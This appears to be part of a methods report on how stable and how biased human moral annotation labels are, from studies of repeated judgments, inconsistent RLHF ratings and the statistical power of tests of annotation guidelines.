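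| Reasons people read | Changed position | Change in confidence among those who kept their position |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting only | About 2% | +0.73 |
| Both sides | 8.5% | +0.36 |
| Opposing only | About 19% | −0.11 |

The 8.5% is 85 people out of 1,000. The other two percentages are estimates that assume the remaining 2,001 people were in two equal groups.

The switches mostly cancelled out. Among people who read both sides, support moved by less than two points on four of the five issues, so a project that recorded only the majority position would have seen no change on those four. The exception was the gold standard for money, where support fell from 51.5% to 44.6% and the majority changed sides. More people said they had made their first choice without any reason on this issue than on any other. Reasons may affect annotators who have no view on an item yet more than those who already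 have one.

Confidence rose among people who read both sides and kept their position, whereas Koriat and colleagues found that writing contrary reasons made people's confidence more realistic. One explanation is that people find it easier to dismiss a reason they are given than one they thought of themselves. The figures in the last column also leave out everyone who switched, presumably the people who found the opposing reasons most convincing. Oktar and colleagues similarly found, in a study of philosophy teaching, that deliberation was associated with higher confidence in moral judgments but not with changes in them.

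Among people who kept their position, those who read only supporting reasons gave them ratings 1.78 points higher on a nine-point scale than those who read only opposing reasons. The researchers think people judge reasons in a way that protects a choice they have already made. The same pattern appeared among people who said they had chosen without any reasons, which the researchers count as strong evidence of bias. But someone who cares a great deal about animals will oppose animal testing and find the reasons against it compelling, even if they aren't protecting an earlier choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

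Both explanations imply that an instruction given after the verdict would have little effect. Thinking about reasons seems to have more effect before people give a verdict. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, where the instruction did change verdicts, people thought about their reasons while judging each dilemma and had no earlier answer to defend. The 2019 paper suggests not asking people to state a position first, because they would then have to admit a mistake to change it. This is another argument for annotation forms that ask for reasons before the label.

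### How often verdicts change on their own

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to judge the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, the agent could sacrifice one person to save others, as in the trolley problem. People answered on a scale from 1 (definitely do it) to 7 (definitely don't). The second rating differed from the first 49% of the time. It crossed the midpoint 14% of the time, changing "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, which is more than a slight shift around the midpoint. More than half of the participants reversed at least one verdict.

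People's verdicts were steadier on some dilemmas than on others. Only 8% of people reversed their verdict on a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs, compared with 20% on diverting poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one.

To check whether people had changed their minds for good reasons, such as thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them with friends, the researchers brought 241 of the participants back for a third session. A well-founded change should last, but people who had reversed a verdict between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing it again. Only 16% of participants said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. People who scored higher on a scale of open-mindedness were no more likely to change their ratings.

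People seem to reverse their moral answers at similar rates over years and over a week. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, reanalysed a survey in which 127 people said three times how far they agreed with general moral statements. Depending on the type of statement, 13–20% of answers reversed over two and a half years, and 10–15% over the following year. If people's views were drifting steadily, far more answers should have reversed over years than over a week, so the similar rates suggest that most reversals are random variation around views that change slowly. The comparison is rough because the questions were different.

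*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) used a task closer to annotation. In the larger of its two studies, 82 people chose which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with their details reordered so that people were less likely to recognise them. On the three pairs that people disagreed about, participants departed from their own usual choice 12–14% of the time, so two of a person's answers picked at random would differ roughly 17–20% of the time. On the other three, where nearly everyone agreed, participants departed from their usual choice 1% of the time or less.

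After each choice, a window showed participants which patient they were about to give the kidney to and let them go back. They changed their answer in fewer than 2% of cases, even on the disputed pairs. The same people readily gave the other answer a few days later, so the window did not catch answers they were unsure of. A prompt such as "Are you sure this label is unbiased?" might do no better.

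Unstable answers are also harder for models to predict. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney task with 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. On average, participants gave an answer that differed from their usual one 6–20% of the time, and more often on harder cases. People who took longer over their answers were, if anything, slightly less stable. The researchers trained a small model on some of each person's choices to predict the rest. These models were wrong 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable group. Part of that difference is weak evidence of how good the models were, because even a perfect model of an erratic person would often fail to predict the next answer.

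Keswani and colleagues point out that not every change is a mistake. Some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were getting tired or because they were working out what they cared about. A developer would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness and learn from changes that reflect what participants care about, but can't tell them apart from the choices alone.

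These rates are a baseline for any test in which raters label an item, read an instruction and label it again. A change in 14% of the labels is about what a week's wait would produce without the instruction. Researchers need a comparison group that labels the items twice, with the same delay but no instruction, to separate the instruction's effect from changes that would have happened anyway.

### Unstable ratings in training data

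Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much of the human feedback used to train chatbots does not record preferences. They searched two public datasets for cases where one annotator had rated nearly the same thing twice on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 such pairs. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

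In PluriHarms, annotators rate how harmful a request is. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort such answers into four kinds: answers from people with no opinion who must fill in the form, opinions formed on the spot from whatever catches the person's attention, errors caused by a confusing task, and genuine preferences. They want developers to repeat and reword some items to find out which kind they have before combining the labels. This would also help with bias guidelines, because raters with no opinion about an item can't have a biased one, and a warning will only give them a hint about what to write.

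They also found that the inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms rated requests 13 points less harmful on average. Leaving out those annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The choice of annotators therefore matters, but the remaining labels weren't necessarily better. A person who rates nearly everything at 100 will look consistent, so a consistency filter may favour harsh raters over careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unclear whether such filtering improves models.

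Some instability may come from the working day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful or distressing work shifts what raters prefer (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Under their hypothesis, a recorded preference is an average over the states that raters were in:

recorded share = Σ (share of labels given in a state × share preferring the reply in that state)

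Suppose 60% of rested raters prefer the gentler of two replies, and 70% do after an hour of reading abuse. If half the labels come from each state, the project records 65%. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would leave it at 65%. The paper presents a way to test for this effect but no evidence that it happens. The possibility is still a good reason not to evaluate a guideline by comparing this month's labels with last month's, since the workload may have changed as well.

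### How a test can miss a change in labels

Suppose a project tests the effect of adding a sentence about omission bias to its guideline. Without the sentence, raters call 60% of harmful acts and 45% of the matching omissions "wrong", a gap of 15 points. With it, the figures are 57.5% and 47.5%, a gap of 10 points. Removing a third of the gap would be a very good result for one sentence, but the test would have to detect a change of only 5 points.

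The project recruits 400 raters, and each labels 20 items. Half of the raters read the guideline. Within each half, 100 raters see only acts and 100 see only omissions. This gives four cells of 2,000 labels each.

Those 2,000 labels are worth fewer than 2,000 labels from different people, because a harsh rater tends to be harsh on every item. Assume that two labels by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, which is quite low. The design effect is the factor by which this increases the variance of the results:

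design effect = 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

effective labels per cell = 2,000 / 1.95 ≈ 1,026

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimated change. All four percentages contribute to it:

standard error = √[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.575 × 0.425 + 0.475 × 0.525) / 1,026] ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points

By the usual standard, a result is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means about 6.1 points. The true change is 5 points, or 1.62 standard errors. The power of the test, meaning its chance of finding a significant result when the effect is real, is therefore:

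power ≈ P(Z > 1.96 − 1.62) ≈ 37%

Researchers usually aim for a power of at least 80%, which requires the true change to be at least 2.8 standard errors. The standard error would have to fall from 3.1 points to about 1.8. Because it shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the project would need about three times as many raters, or 1,200.

A change in confidence is much easier to detect. Suppose each rater also says how sure they are of each label, and the guideline lowers raters' average confidence by 0.3 standard deviations. The project can ignore which version people saw and compare the 200 raters who read the guideline with the 200 who didn't. The standard error of the difference is √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1 standard deviations, so the shift is three standard errors and the power is about 85%.

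The two effects are about the same size, since the 5-point change is also about 0.3 standard deviations of raters' average labels. The test for a change in the bias gap has less power because it estimates a difference between two differences. It compares four groups of 100 people, while the confidence test compares two groups of 200, so its standard error is twice as large.

With 400 raters, the project has about a 54% chance (0.85 × 0.63) of finding that confidence changed significantly and labels did not, even though both changed. This assumes that chance errors in the two measures are independent. The project might well conclude that the guideline only makes raters less sure of themselves. The same difference in statistical power may explain some of the published contrast between confidence and answers, including in Koriat and colleagues' experiments.

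Reporting a range of plausible values makes this mistake less likely. If the project observed a change of exactly 5 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1 to 11 points. The guideline might have widened the gap slightly or removed three-quarters of it, so "no effect on labels" would be a poor summary.

Small tests can also overstate how well a guideline works. Since only changes of 6.1 points or more count as significant, any significant reduction in the gap would make the guideline appear to remove at least 40% of the bias, when it really removed 33%. A company that tries ten guidelines in small tests and adopts the ones with significant results will find that they work less well than they did in the tests.

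### Showing each rater both versions

A more efficient way to gain statistical power is to have every rater label ten acts and ten omissions, each from a different case. A harsh rater raises the figures for both acts and omissions, so the harshness cancels out in the difference between them.

| Question | What each rater labels | Power with 400 raters | Raters needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
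| Did the bias gap shrink by a third? | One version only | 37% | 1,200 |
| Did the bias gap shrink by a third? | Both versions, from different cases | 64% | 590 |
| Did confidence shift by 0.3 standard deviations? | Either | 85% | 350 |

The middle row assumes that the bias is equally strong in every rater. If it varies, the project will need more people.

Another reason to give each rater both versions is theoretical. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that researchers can't accurately estimate the size of moral framing effects from experiments in which each person sees only one version. These experiments measure only the average difference between two groups, which could come from a few people who change their verdict completely or from many who each change it a little.

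Putting the two versions of a case side by side is riskier, because comparison can change the judgment the project wants to measure. *Moral preference reversals*, which reports six studies with 719 people, compared directly killing one person to save many with indirectly killing one person to save a few. People thought the direct killing was worse when they rated the acts separately, but thought the indirect killing was worse when they evaluated the two together. Annotators normally see one item at a time, so a test should usually present items that way too. If a rater does see both versions of a case, the versions should appear in different sessions.

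### What a sound test records

The project should assign raters to the guideline at random and run both groups during the same weeks, so that fatigue or an upsetting batch affects them equally. It should also decide in advance that the change in the bias gap is the main result, and choose the number of raters to suit that question. It then needs to record:

- Labels for both versions of every case, with and without the guideline. The project can then report how far each figure moved as well as how far the gap shrank.
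- Raters' confidence in each label, in a separate field. If the form has only one scale, running from "definitely wrong" to "definitely acceptable", a rater who becomes less sure will move toward the middle, and this will look like a change of verdict.
- A second label for some of the same items, a week or more later, from raters in both groups. This shows whether the guideline's effect lasts and how many labels change without it.
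- Labels for pairs of cases that test an unrelated bias. If the guideline is about omissions, these could be pairs in which the same careless act turns out well or badly.

Confidence ratings are more useful when raters label the same items twice. A project without an answer key can't measure calibration, but it can check how often raters repeat the labels they were 90% sure of. If they repeat only 75% of them, they were overconfident, at least about their own opinions. A guideline that brings the two figures together has done some good, even if the labels stay the same. Matching figures don't show that the labels are right, because a rater can repeat a biased label every time.

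Measuring the unrelated bias shows whether the guideline's effect transfers to other biases, which Axt's results suggest it won't. It can also reveal whether the omission gap narrowed only because of random switching. If the guideline just confused raters into flipping one label in six at random, the omission gap would shrink from 15 points to 10, the improvement the project hoped for. But the gap for the unrelated bias would also shrink by a third, whereas a guideline that reduces only the omission bias would leave it unchanged.

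Detecting that second change would take as many raters as detecting the first. A check that needs fewer labels is to include a few cases on which almost everyone agrees. If raters flipped one label in six, agreement on such a case would drop from 99% to about 83%, and a few hundred labels would be enough to detect the drop.
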